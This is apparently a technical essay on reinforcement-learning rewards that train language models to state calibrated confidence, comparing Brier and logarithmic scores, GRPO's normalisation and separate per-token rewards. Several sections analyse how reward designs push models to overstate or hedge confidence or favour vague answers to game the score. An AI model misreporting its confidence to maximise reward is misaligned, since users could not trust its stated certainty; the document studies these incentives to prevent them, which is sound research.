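This is the reward that Damani and colleagues used, with λ and k both equal to 1. Equal weights, w(t) = 1, give

f(q) = q

g(q) = q + ln(1 − q)

The table compares the two.

| Stated confidence | Right, w = 2(1 − t) | Wrong, w = 2(1 − t) | Right, w = 1 | Wrong, w = 1 |
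|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.60 | −0.32 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.99 | −3.62 |

Two research groups arrived at these rewards by averaging over thresholds. One of them, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a random threshold in each prompt and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with the threshold reward. The model refused to answer about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too often at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. The group attributes both problems to noise from drawing a new threshold for every example. Averaging removes that noise because it scores each output against all thresholds at once.

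Before averaging, they rescaled the reward to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. This multiplies the differences between the rewards by 2(1 − t) but leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. Averaging the rescaled reward with equal weights therefore gives the Brier-based reward, while averaging the original reward with equal weights gives the version with the logarithm. On the original scale, a wrong answer at a threshold of 99% loses 99 points, so high thresholds have much more influence on the average.

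Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, chose the original scale. They proposed the resulting score for evaluating models, not training them, and suggested giving high thresholds even more weight where mistakes are dangerous. Their penalty has no limit, and some models score very badly because of it. GPT-4o got 11.7% of problems right on AIME, a mathematics competition, and averaged −5.06 points per problem. It must therefore have lost an average of nearly 6 points per mistake, which is the penalty for a wrong answer at about 99.9% confidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies the score to AI agents, warns that one wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate a whole evaluation. In training, such an answer could similarly outweigh the ordinary rewards in its group, so a developer would have to cap the confidence that the model can state.

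### Clipping the logarithmic score

Thresholds also explain why no finite bonus can repair the plain logarithmic score. For this score, f is ln q, so the weight is w(t) = 1/t. The total weight between zero and any positive threshold is infinite, so the safe construction would need an infinite bonus for right answers.

Setting a minimum confidence solves the problem because it leaves out the lowest thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues derive a reward from thresholds between ε and 1 − ε, with most of the weight near the two ends. For confidences in that range,

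f(q) = ln(q/ε)/L and g(q) = ln[(1 − q)/(1 − ε)]/L, where L = ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

Clipping counts confidence reports below ε as ε and those above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. With ε at 1%, right and wrong answers both earn zero at the bottom of the range, so the condition at zero holds. At a confidence of 60%, a right answer earns 0.89 and a wrong one −0.20. At 99%, the top of the range, they earn 1 and −1, so clipping also limits the penalty for a confident error. Tan and colleagues trace this idea to Shuford and colleagues, who described a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in 1966.

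With clipping, the reward no longer distinguishes between confidences of 0.1% and 1%, and a model gains nothing by raising its chance of being right from one to the other. This hardly matters for most purposes, but a developer who needs to tell very rare events apart would have to choose a smaller ε, which also raises the penalty for a confident error relative to that for a moderate one.

### Unequal rewards for effort

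With λ and k both at 1, a small gain in accuracy raises the expected reward by 2p times its size, so the incentive to improve on hard questions is weak. This matters most when a model can improve on only one of two questions. Raising its chance on a hard question from 10% to 30% adds 0.08 to the expected reward, while raising its chance on an easy one from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would favour improving on the hard question, which would add 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the easy one.

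Doubling λ to 2 changes the honest value to p + p². The improvement on the hard question is then worth 0.28, slightly more than the other, which is worth 0.27. In general, the slope of the honest value at p = 1 is (λ + k)/(λ − k) times its slope at p = 0. That ratio is infinite when λ equals k, 3 when λ is twice k, and about 1.2 when λ is ten times k.

A larger λ evens out the effort but makes honesty a smaller part of the reward. In the table, λ stays at 1 and k decreases, which has the same effect as raising λ and then rescaling.

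| k (λ = 1) | Value of a small gain at p = 10% | Value of a small gain at p = 90% | Cost of misstating confidence by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.004 |

No choice of f and g completely avoids this trade-off. A small gain in accuracy is worth f(p) − g(p). A strict incentive for honesty requires f to rise and g to fall as p increases, so this value grows with p. The model therefore gains more from improving on questions it already answers well. The value is the same at every p only if the reward does not depend on the stated confidence.

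The same curvature also gives the model a reason to check its work. Under the reward p², an answer with a 50% chance of being right is worth 0.25. If the model finds out for certain whether the answer is right, it can report 100% half the time and 0% the other half, for an average reward of 0.5. Checking therefore raises the average reward even if the model can't find a better answer, which it wouldn't do if only correctness were rewarded.

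Educational researchers noticed that marking affects how much students want to learn. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, compared students' incentives to study under a proper score and under ordinary marking. The comparison matters for a model when training time is short or when improving on some questions makes it worse at others. It matters less when the model has unlimited capacity, since every improvement still raises its reward.

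### Which errors a reward tolerates

Under the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses the same expected reward whether it states 80% or 40%. Other safe rewards penalise errors in one direction more than the other. If the true chance is p and the model states q, it accepts bets it should decline when q is too high, and declines bets it should accept when q is too low. These are the bets whose thresholds t lie between p and q, and the expected loss is the integral of |t − p|·v(t) over that interval, where v(t) = w(t)/(1 − t).

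If v is constant, overstating and understating confidence by the same amount reduce the expected reward equally. If v falls as t rises, the bets above p carry less weight than those below it, so overstating reduces the reward less. If v rises, understating reduces it less. Tan and colleagues use this difference to order rewards from those that penalise overconfidence least to those that penalise underconfidence least. They built two adjustable families, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, to fill gaps in this order. The k in these names sets the strength of the asymmetry and is unrelated to the confidence weight k. The table gives several examples for a true chance of 60%, all scaled so that a right answer with confidence 1 earns 1 and a wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0.

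| Reward | v(t) is proportional to | Cost of stating 80% | Cost of stating 40% | Value of a small gain at 10% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1/(1 + 1000t) | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 1/(1 + 4t) | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.33 | 1.51 |
| Brier, λ = k = 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1/(5 − 4t) | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 2.13 |
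| Equal weights, w = 1 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

As the tilt shrinks, both the Overconfidence and Underconfidence rewards approach the Brier reward. As it grows, the Underconfidence rewards approach the version with equal weights, and the Overconfidence rewards approach the correctness-only reward, although that reward penalises neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

The last two columns show that, in this ordering, schemes that penalise overconfidence more heavily give less reward for progress on hard questions. These two properties need not go together. The Brier reward with λ = 1 and k = 0.25 has slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 at the same two points, yet it penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally.

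The truth is the single best report under all of these rewards except "correctness only". Tan and colleagues suggest that the tilt matters when a model is unsure of its own chance of being right, but that can't be the whole explanation for a model that maximises expected reward. If such a model thinks its chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, its overall chance is 60%, and 60% is the best report under every reward in the table that depends on confidence.

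The tilt matters if the model cannot control its report exactly. Suppose the true chance is 60% and the stated number lands 20 points above or below the model's target with equal probability. Under the Brier reward, the best target is 60%. Under equal weights it is about 52%, because overshooting reduces the reward more than undershooting does, and under Overconfidence-4 it is about 64%. Rounding has a much smaller effect. If the model can state only certain values, such as whole percentages, the best report is always the nearest allowed value above or below the true chance.

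Under any safe reward, a risk-averse model would understate its confidence or report it truthfully, but never overstate it. The stated odds still equal the true odds multiplied by a ratio of marginal utilities, which is now u′(f(q))/u′(g(q)). This ratio is at most 1 because, in a safe reward, a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence. Under the pure Brier score, by contrast, risk aversion can push low confidences up towards one half. But the condition that removes the incentive to answer wrongly also gives a risk-averse model a reason to hedge against being wrong by understating its confidence.

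### Partial credit, noisy grading and abstention

The conditions for a safe reward assume that every answer is either fully right or fully wrong. Suppose a grader gives half a point for "the early 1930s" and a full point for the exact year. The vague answer is certain to earn half a point, so the model can predict its mark perfectly and avoid any penalty. With λ and k both at 1, its total reward is 0.5. Answering 1932 has a higher expected mark, 0.6, but an expected penalty of 0.24 even when the model reports its confidence honestly, which reduces the total to 0.36. The joint reward therefore favours the vaguer answer even though λ equals k.

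Lowering k below about 0.42 would fix this example, but no positive k is low enough for all cases. If the vague answer earned 0.59 for certain, k would have to be below about 0.04. With partial credit, the penalty depends on how unpredictable the mark is as well as on its average, so a model can accept a lower average mark in exchange for a more predictable one.

Splitting a response into parts that are each right or wrong avoids some of the difficulty. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give several different answers, each with its own confidence, such as three possible diagnoses for each case in a medical set. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. With three answers, each correct one adds 1 but each squared gap counts for a third, so λ is three times k and the reward for improving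 an unlikely answer is less lopsided than with a single answer. When only one answer can be right, the bonus works like the one Shuford and colleagues offered students.

Grading mistakes create a different problem. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an 81.5% chance of being marked right, so the model does best by reporting 81.5%. If the error rates are the same for every answer, the answer most likely to be right is still the most likely to pass. If the grader is easier on some kinds of answer than others, a safe reward favours the answer most likely to pass, even if another is more likely to be right, and a reported confidence that matches its chance of passing. Comparing the model's confidence with the same grader's marks would not reveal the error.

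Tan and colleagues propose a way to encourage a model to abstain when it is unsure, without a separate category for abstentions. They take a safe reward and subtract its values at a chosen confidence s, giving rewards of f(q) − f(s) and g(q) − g(s). For the Brier reward with λ and k at 1, the honest value becomes (p − s)², which is lowest at p = s. A certainly wrong answer with confidence 0 earns s², so the model does better by giving up until p reaches 2s, rather than s as they describe. With s at 30%, it would give up on everything below 60%.

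If the grader can recognise an abstention, a fixed credit is simpler. Under the original reward, a credit of 0.25 makes answering worthwhile only when p² is above 0.25, so the chance of being right must be above 50%. Above that point, the model still does best by giving its most likely answer and the true confidence. A nonsense answer earns 0, which is less than the credit for an open abstention, so there is no incentive to disguise an abstention as an attempt. But as with k = 2, there is also no incentive to improve an answer whose chance of being right would stay below 50%.

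It isn't always clear what should count as an abstention. If a question leaves out a necessary fact, "not enough information" could be a correct answer that deserves 100% confidence, or the model could guess and report a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave the choice open.

When a model states its confidence, someone else can also decide whether to use the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) returns to the method that failed for Wu, Liu and colleagues, in which the prompt contains the threshold and the model decides whether to answer. That method suits a user who knows how much certainty a task requires, but a stated confidence is more useful when several people with different thresholds will rely on the same answer.

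## Whether training makes a model act as if it were averse to risk

The risk-averse contestant understates confidence because extra payment is worth less to them once they have earned the bonus for a right answer. A language model in training has nothing to spend its reward on, so any aversion to risk would have to come from how the training procedure turns rewards into updates.

### Why the bonus should not matter

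Training aims to raise the average reward over many questions. For an answer with true chance p, that average is

λp − k[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The bonus appears only in the first term, which does not contain q, so the best report is q = p whether λ is 0, 1 or 100. Damani and colleagues use the same observation as the first step in proving that their reward favours honest confidence.

Training also gives the model no reason to avoid risk. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.6 on the bridge question makes the rewards vary less but lowers their average. Because training adds up the rewards over many questions and gives no extra weight to the bad ones, the smaller variation does not make up for the lower average.

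The argument still holds when training subtracts the group's average reward. Two outputs that both answer 1932 receive the same bonus, so any difference between their rewards comes from the confidence score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the subtraction multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G for groups of G outputs, which changes its size but not its direction.

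Training can make a model act as if it were averse to risk if it transforms the rewards before averaging them. Suppose a developer caps every reward at 0.8. A right answer then earns the same reward at any confidence above about 55%, while a wrong answer still earns less as confidence rises. The best confidence to report is therefore about 55%, whether the true chance of being right is 60% or 90%. Economists would call a fixed curve applied to every reward a utility function, and this one is risk-averse because it goes flat at the top. Other transformations are harder to classify because their effect on one output's reward depends on the other outputs in the group.

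### Dividing by the spread of rewards

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four outputs all answer 1932, which has a 60% chance of being right, but state different confidences. If the answer is right, their rewards run from 0.75 to 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.079. If it is wrong, they run from −0.25 to −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.146. The table gives the resulting advantages, and its last two columns average them, weighting the right case by 60% and the wrong case by 40%.

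| Stated confidence | Divided, if right | Divided, if wrong | Average with division | Average without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.46 | 1.27 | −0.37 | 0.005 |
| 60% | −0.32 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 70% | 0.57 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| 80% | 1.20 | −1.41 | 0.16 | −0.025 |

Training favours the honest 60% without the division, but with it favours 70%, followed by 80%. The rewards differ more when the answer is wrong, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain from confidence in a right answer.

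The error then feeds on itself. When the stated confidences cluster tightly around some q, the spread of rewards is proportional to 1 − q after a right answer and to q after a wrong one. Those are also the rates at which a higher confidence gains and loses reward, so the division cancels them. What remains is an upward push with weight p and a downward push with weight 1 − p:

Average push on q ∝ p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

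The current value of q no longer matters. If the true chance is above one half, the confidence rises to the top of the scale, and if it is below one half, the confidence falls to the bottom. With only two outputs in a group, the result is exact. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. When the shared answer is right, the more confident output therefore gets +1, however small the difference in reward.

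Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern in two experiments that rewarded forecasts of random yes-or-no outcomes with the logarithmic score alone. In the first, 10,000 made-up questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance of a "yes", and a minimal model learned which of 99 probabilities to state for each category. After training with the division, it stated 1% for every category with a true chance below one half and 99% for every category with a true chance above one half. Its calibration error was 0.24, about what such a rule should produce when the true chances are spread evenly. Without the division, the error was 0.002.

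In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in real cells.

| Training method | Calibration error, made-up data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO (average of the other outputs as baseline) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
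| PPO (a second model supplies the baseline) | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

A forecast counts as accurate here whenever it falls on the correct side of one half, so a developer watching accuracy would have missed the problem. All four methods also limit how far one batch can move the model, and Bereket and Leskovec found no bias from that step. They calculated that the Brier score should have the same problem, but did not train a model on it.

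In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search the news and forecast real events. They used the Brier score and the logarithmic score, each with and without dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. Under both scores, the division made the forecasts steadily worse, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same. The forecasts got worse mostly because the stated probabilities became too extreme and matched actual frequencies less well. They also extended the theory to events with more than two outcomes. In a large group, the division in effect replaces each outcome's probability with that probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. Depending on the spreads, this can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability from one outcome to another.

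The flattening case matters for a joint reward because outputs in the same group often give different answers. For example, a large group might be made up in equal parts of 1932 at 60%, 1932 at 90%, 1931 at 90%, and "Unknown" at 0%. If λ and k are both 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.72 if 1932 is right, 0.66 if 1931 is right, and 0.34 if neither is. When the rewards in each case are divided by that case's standard deviation, the best confidence to attach to 1932 is about 50%. If λ is 0 instead, the three standard deviations are nearly equal, and the best confidence is 60%.

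In this group, the bonus lowers the stated confidence, as it does for a risk-averse person, but through a different mechanism. The bonus widens the spread of rewards whenever some outputs are right and others wrong, which gives more relative weight to questions that every output gets wrong. Once the model settles on one answer, every output gets the same bonus and the push towards the extremes returns. A developer using the standard division could therefore see confidence fall early in training and become extreme later, though nobody seems to have looked for this with a joint reward.

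Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division, so their results do not show how it would affect the rewards they tested. Their proofs concern expected reward, and a developer who uses one of their rewards with the original form of GRPO is no longer maximising expected reward.

The division changes the objective even when the model states no confidence. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with a plain right-or-wrong reward it makes training maximise 2·arcsin√s instead of s, where s is the share of outputs to a question that are right. Raising s from 5% to 15% adds 0.34 to this objective, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. The curve transforms the chance of success rather than the payoffs, so it is not a utility function.

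### Rewarding only the best output

A developer who plans to generate several answers and keep the best one might train on the highest reward in each group instead of the average. This encourages variety in both the answers and their stated confidence. Suppose 1932 has a 60% chance of being right, and two outputs both give that answer, one with 100% confidence and the other with 0%. The higher of their two rewards is 1 if 1932 is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it averages 0.6, compared with 0.36 if both outputs honestly report 60%.

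A model draws its outputs independently, so it cannot reliably assign one to each role, but it can still gain by varying its reports. When the answer is right, the best of N outputs is the most confident one, and when it is wrong, the best is the least confident. Maximising the average under the Brier-based reward gives a rule for F, the share of reports that should fall below any given q:

F/(1 − F) = [q/(1 − q) ÷ p/(1 − p)]^(1/(N − 1))

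With two outputs and p = 0.6, a quarter of the reports should be below 33% and a quarter above 82%, and the better of the two rewards then averages 0.44. With eight outputs, 41% of the reports should be below 10% and 44% above 90%. The median report is still 60%, but a user who sees only one report learns very little from it.

The answers also spread out. If two outputs give contradictory answers with certainty, 1932 and 1931, and a third gives "Unknown" with confidence 0, the best of the three rewards averages 0.85.

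It matters a lot whether the selection happens before or after marking. Damani and colleagues generated several answers from a trained model and kept the one with the highest stated confidence. Accuracy rose with the number of answers, and rose further when they took a vote weighted by confidence. Training on the reward of an answer chosen this way would not favour exaggerated confidence, because the choice cannot depend on the outcome. The average reward is highest when the model's most likely answer is chosen and its stated confidence is honest, and honest reports achieve both.

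Forecasting contests that pay only the winner have a related problem, and a GRPO group of two is the same contest repeated over many questions. If two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance and one of them reports 60%, the other can win 60% of the time by reporting either 61% or 100%, because only the ranking of the scores counts. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this kind of competition in 2007 and found that forecasters who want to beat their rivals report more extreme probabilities.

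Jens Witkowski and colleagues later designed a contest that restores honesty by drawing winners at random, with each forecaster's chance of winning rising linearly with their score. It relies on the same principle as paying experimental subjects in lottery chances. Training can get the same result more simply by using the average reward without the division.

| What training does with the rewards | Effect on the stated confidence | Relation to a utility function |
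|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the group average | None | Equivalent to a linear one |
| Caps high rewards | Down, for likely answers | Is one, and risk-averse |
| Divides by the spread, all outputs giving one answer | Up if p is above one half, down if below | Resembles a risk-seeking one |
| Divides by the spread, outputs giving different answers | Down in the example, though it can go either way | Resembles hedging |
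| Counts only the best output | Towards both 0% and 100% | Risk-seeking, if the other outputs are held fixed |
| Rewards only the top-ranked forecast | Towards the nearer extreme | Resembles a risk-seeking one |

A utility function gives each reward a fixed value. After the division, a reward of 0.84 may count for a lot in one group and very little in another, so no single utility function can describe how rewards are valued. The best-output objective is closer to a utility function. An output adds value only if its reward beats the best of the others, so its value stays flat up to that point and then rises, as in a risk-seeking utility function.

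### Attitudes to risk in described gambles

A model trained to maximize average reward may still act cautiously when a prompt offers it dollars or points. Those amounts are text in the prompt, not the reward it was trained on, and its response to them depends on what it has learned about how people and assistants handle money. Whether it would hedge under an announced payment scheme therefore has to be tested.

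Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20, and recorded the sure amount at which each model switched. A risk-neutral chooser would switch at 10, and one with square-root utility at 5. Among the full-size OpenAI models, newer ones came closer to neutral: GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The GPT-5.6 result counts as neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models simply calculate the expected value. Older models were closer to neutral when the prompt let them reason first or showed all the sure amounts together, which supports this explanation.

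The models were risk-neutral when the stakes were tokens, but not when they were large sums of money. In a second experiment, a gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how much of the expected value the models would give up for a guaranteed payment.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
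| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

A person with square-root utility would give up 6.7% at every stake. By that standard, at the top of the range, all four models were more cautious than the quiz contestant. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. Claude Opus 5's caution also depended on who would receive the tokens. It switched at 9.10 when playing for itself and at 7.98 when playing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol played the same way in both cases.

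Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found the same split between small and large sums. They tested 54 models and kept the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough to interpret. With prizes of $10, models often treated the choice as a maths problem, and the most common result was exactly what maximising expected value would give. Differences between models appeared only when the stakes reached about $1,000. Even then, a model's choices between lotteries did not predict how risky its advice was on real people's dilemmas. So it would be unwise to infer from a lottery test how a model will report its confidence.

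Some apparent caution may just be a way of breaking ties. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of choices where the sure option had the same expected value. Choosing the sure option there doesn't lower the expected payoff, so a risk-neutral model could do it too. The same models showed little of the loss aversion typical of people. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many utility functions to models' choices, from straight lines to the curves of prospect theory. A good fit to those choices would not show that the model applies the same curve to other tasks.

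### Confidence under announced scoring rules

Experiments that announce a scoring rule come closer to the joint reward. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer, get nothing for abstaining, and lose points for a wrong answer. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is at least 99% sure. The models hardly ever abstained, even on very hard questions, and their stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose.

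If models were strongly averse to risk, abstentions should have risen sharply. These models did not even protect their average score. On one very hard test, GPT-5-nano averaged −0.69 at the higher penalties, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. When Wang and colleagues used the model's stated confidence to decide which questions it answered, the average rose to almost zero. The scoring rule did not reward accurate confidence, so the models had no second reward to hedge with, and their flat confidence is not evidence against hedging.

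Apparent caution can also be a response to the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when the prompt gave the probability that a candidate answer was correct, the models scored only 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold rule and 1 means following it.

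Larger models do better but still perform poorly. Moon notes that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, yet at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by always abstaining. In another study that Moon reviews, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. That is far too cautious, whereas the models Wang and colleagues tested were far too bold, and a single attitude to risk would not easily explain both results.

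None of these studies tests whether a model hedges between its answer and its stated confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) has most of what such a test needs. Its prompt lists the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and asks for a confidence to four decimal places, but the points do not depend on the stated confidence.

A direct test could adapt the experiments on people by giving a model two prompts, one announcing payment for both the answer and the confidence, and the other announcing payment for only one of them, drawn at random. The questions could be about dice, as in Armantier and Treich's experiment. At a true chance of 70%, with λ and k equal, someone with square-root utility would report 58% under the first prompt and 65% under the second. A model that calculates expected values would report 70% under both. The test would also need to vary the stakes, since a model may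 be risk-neutral over ten dollars but not over ten million.

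## Giving the answer and the confidence separate rewards

Both the joint reward and payment on one task assign a single number to the whole output, so the confidence score affects which answer the model learns to give. That is why k must not exceed λ. This condition is unnecessary if the answer is trained only on correctness and the stated confidence only on the confidence score.

### One reward for each part of the output

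A language model writes its output as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In GRPO, every token in an output normally gets the same advantage. A developer can instead calculate two advantages, applying the one based on correctness to the answer's tokens and the one based on the confidence score to the tokens that state the confidence. If the answer comes first, the expected rewards are

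Answer tokens: λp

Confidence tokens: −k(q − p)² − kp(1 − p)

The answer tokens get the highest expected reward when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct, whatever the value of k. That answer fixes p before the model states its confidence, so the best report is q = p. The penalty for being unsure, p(1 − p), still applies, but training no longer uses it to choose between answers. The logarithmic score is also safe here, although no finite bonus makes it safe in a joint reward.

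The table shows the advantages for the earlier group of four outputs to the bridge question, with λ = 1, k = 3 and 1932 as the right answer.

| Output | Joint reward, all tokens | Separate, answer tokens | Separate, confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932, confidence 0.6 | 0.755 | 0.5 | 0.255 |
| 1932, confidence 0.9 | 1.205 | 0.5 | 0.705 |
| 1931, confidence 0.9 | −2.195 | −0.5 | −1.695 |
| "Unknown", confidence 0 | 0.235 | −0.5 | 0.735 |

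The two separate advantages add up to the joint one, so separating the rewards changes only which tokens each advantage applies to. The joint reward makes "Unknown" more likely, while separate rewards make it less likely but still reinforce the accurate confidence of 0 after it. If neither year is right, "Unknown" has an advantage of 1.485 under the joint reward, but all four answers have an advantage of 0 when they are rewarded for correctness alone.

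Separate rewards also avoid two weaknesses of the safe joint reward. An improvement on a hard question earns as much as an equal improvement on an easy one. If the grader gives partial credit, a vague answer earns no extra reward for having a predictable mark.

Separate rewards also make the training signal for confidence less noisy. For an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right and λ = k = 1, the joint reward has a variance of about 0.35. The confidence score alone has a variance of about 0.01, because it leaves out the large bonus for a correct answer.

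Even with separate rewards, the stated confidence can be distorted. For example, it can drift towards 0% or 100% if training divides the confidence rewards by their spread.

### Scoring confidence in a finished answer

The simplest way to separate the rewards is to fix the answer before training the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer trivia questions. They then gave it each question and answer as a fixed input, asked for a confidence from 0 to 10, and rewarded only that confidence, using a clipped logarithmic score.

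This reward has no bonus for correctness. When Damani and colleagues trained whole outputs on the Brier score alone, their model ended up giving empty answers. But with this reward, accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% with or without the training, while the calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023. In four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the error also fell and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

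Training on trivia did not always improve calibration on other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, the error was about the same with training (0.293) as without it (0.282).

Supervised learning can train the confidence without sampling any numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used the probability πᵢ that the model assigns to stating each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. Their loss is the average Brier score over these possible reports:

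Loss = Σ πᵢ(i/100 − c)²

Expected loss = p(1 − p) + Σ πᵢ(i/100 − p)²

The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to p. Because the loss is a smooth function of the probabilities, the developer can calculate directly how to adjust each one, whereas reinforcement learning requires trying different percentages and comparing their rewards.

After training on HotpotQA, calibration error on that dataset fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for a Llama model and from 0.677 to 0.103 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for a Qwen model. Under a proper score, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its honest confidence, but that doesn't guarantee it will learn to do so in training.

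### A second model as the judge

A developer can completely separate the rewards for the answer and the confidence by training another model to estimate the confidence. Damani and colleagues did this as a comparison for their joint reward. They collected answers from the model trained only for correctness and trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict which were right.

The judge had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on average across six unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for the joint reward. It also requires the developer to train and run two large models. A second judge, a linear formula applied to the answering model's internal activity, takes much less compute but had errors of 0.10 and 0.38. Neither judge could affect the answers, so accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 63.0%, slightly above the 62.1% under the joint reward.

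*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also compared an external judge with the joint reward, using Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics. The measure was how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On mathematics, the judge scored 83% and the joint reward 76%. On other subjects, the judge scored 57% and the joint reward 66%. The judge seems to have learned signs of error that are specific to mathematics.

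Economists use observers for a similar purpose, as in the earlier experiment with asset-market traders. Observers have no other payment to hedge and cannot change the traders' decisions. But they report their own beliefs, which are a poor substitute if the experimenter wants to know what the traders think.

This matters less to someone using a language model, who mainly wants to know the chance that an answer is right. But a judge may lack information that the answering model has, and the judge can become outdated if the answering model keeps learning. Training the answer and the confidence as separate parts of one output avoids both problems. Economists can't separate the rewards this way for a single subject, because the same person collects both payments.

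### Training both parts at once

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents DCPO, a method that trains answers and confidence in the same run. The model reasons and answers, writes a marker, and then states its confidence. A reward for correctness trains everything before the marker, and a separate reward trains the confidence after it.

Ma and colleagues argue that, without separate rewards, accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Such a model needs to lower its average confidence, and it can do so by producing high-confidence outputs less often. If those outputs are right more often than the others, accuracy falls. They prove that, under these conditions, the change that most improves calibration works against accuracy.

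The proof is narrower than the argument. It uses a loss based on the average confidence across a question's outputs and holds average accuracy fixed while the mix of outputs changes. Damani and colleagues' joint reward instead compares each output's confidence with whether that output is correct. If an overconfident model always states 95%, its Brier penalty is 0.0025 when it is right and 0.9025 when it is wrong, so the confidence score also favours right answers. Even where the goals conflict during training, the same output can be best for both in the end, as it is when λ = k.

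The experiments are better evidence for separating the two rewards. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison with three training runs per method. Both studies used Qwen3-8B, but with different training settings and test sets. The table gives accuracy followed by calibration error.

| Training | Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Fan and colleagues, mathematics | Fan and colleagues, code |
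|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4%, 0.372 | 70.6%, 0.199 | 58.1%, 0.182 |
| Joint reward, λ = k = 1 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 55.3%, 0.075 |
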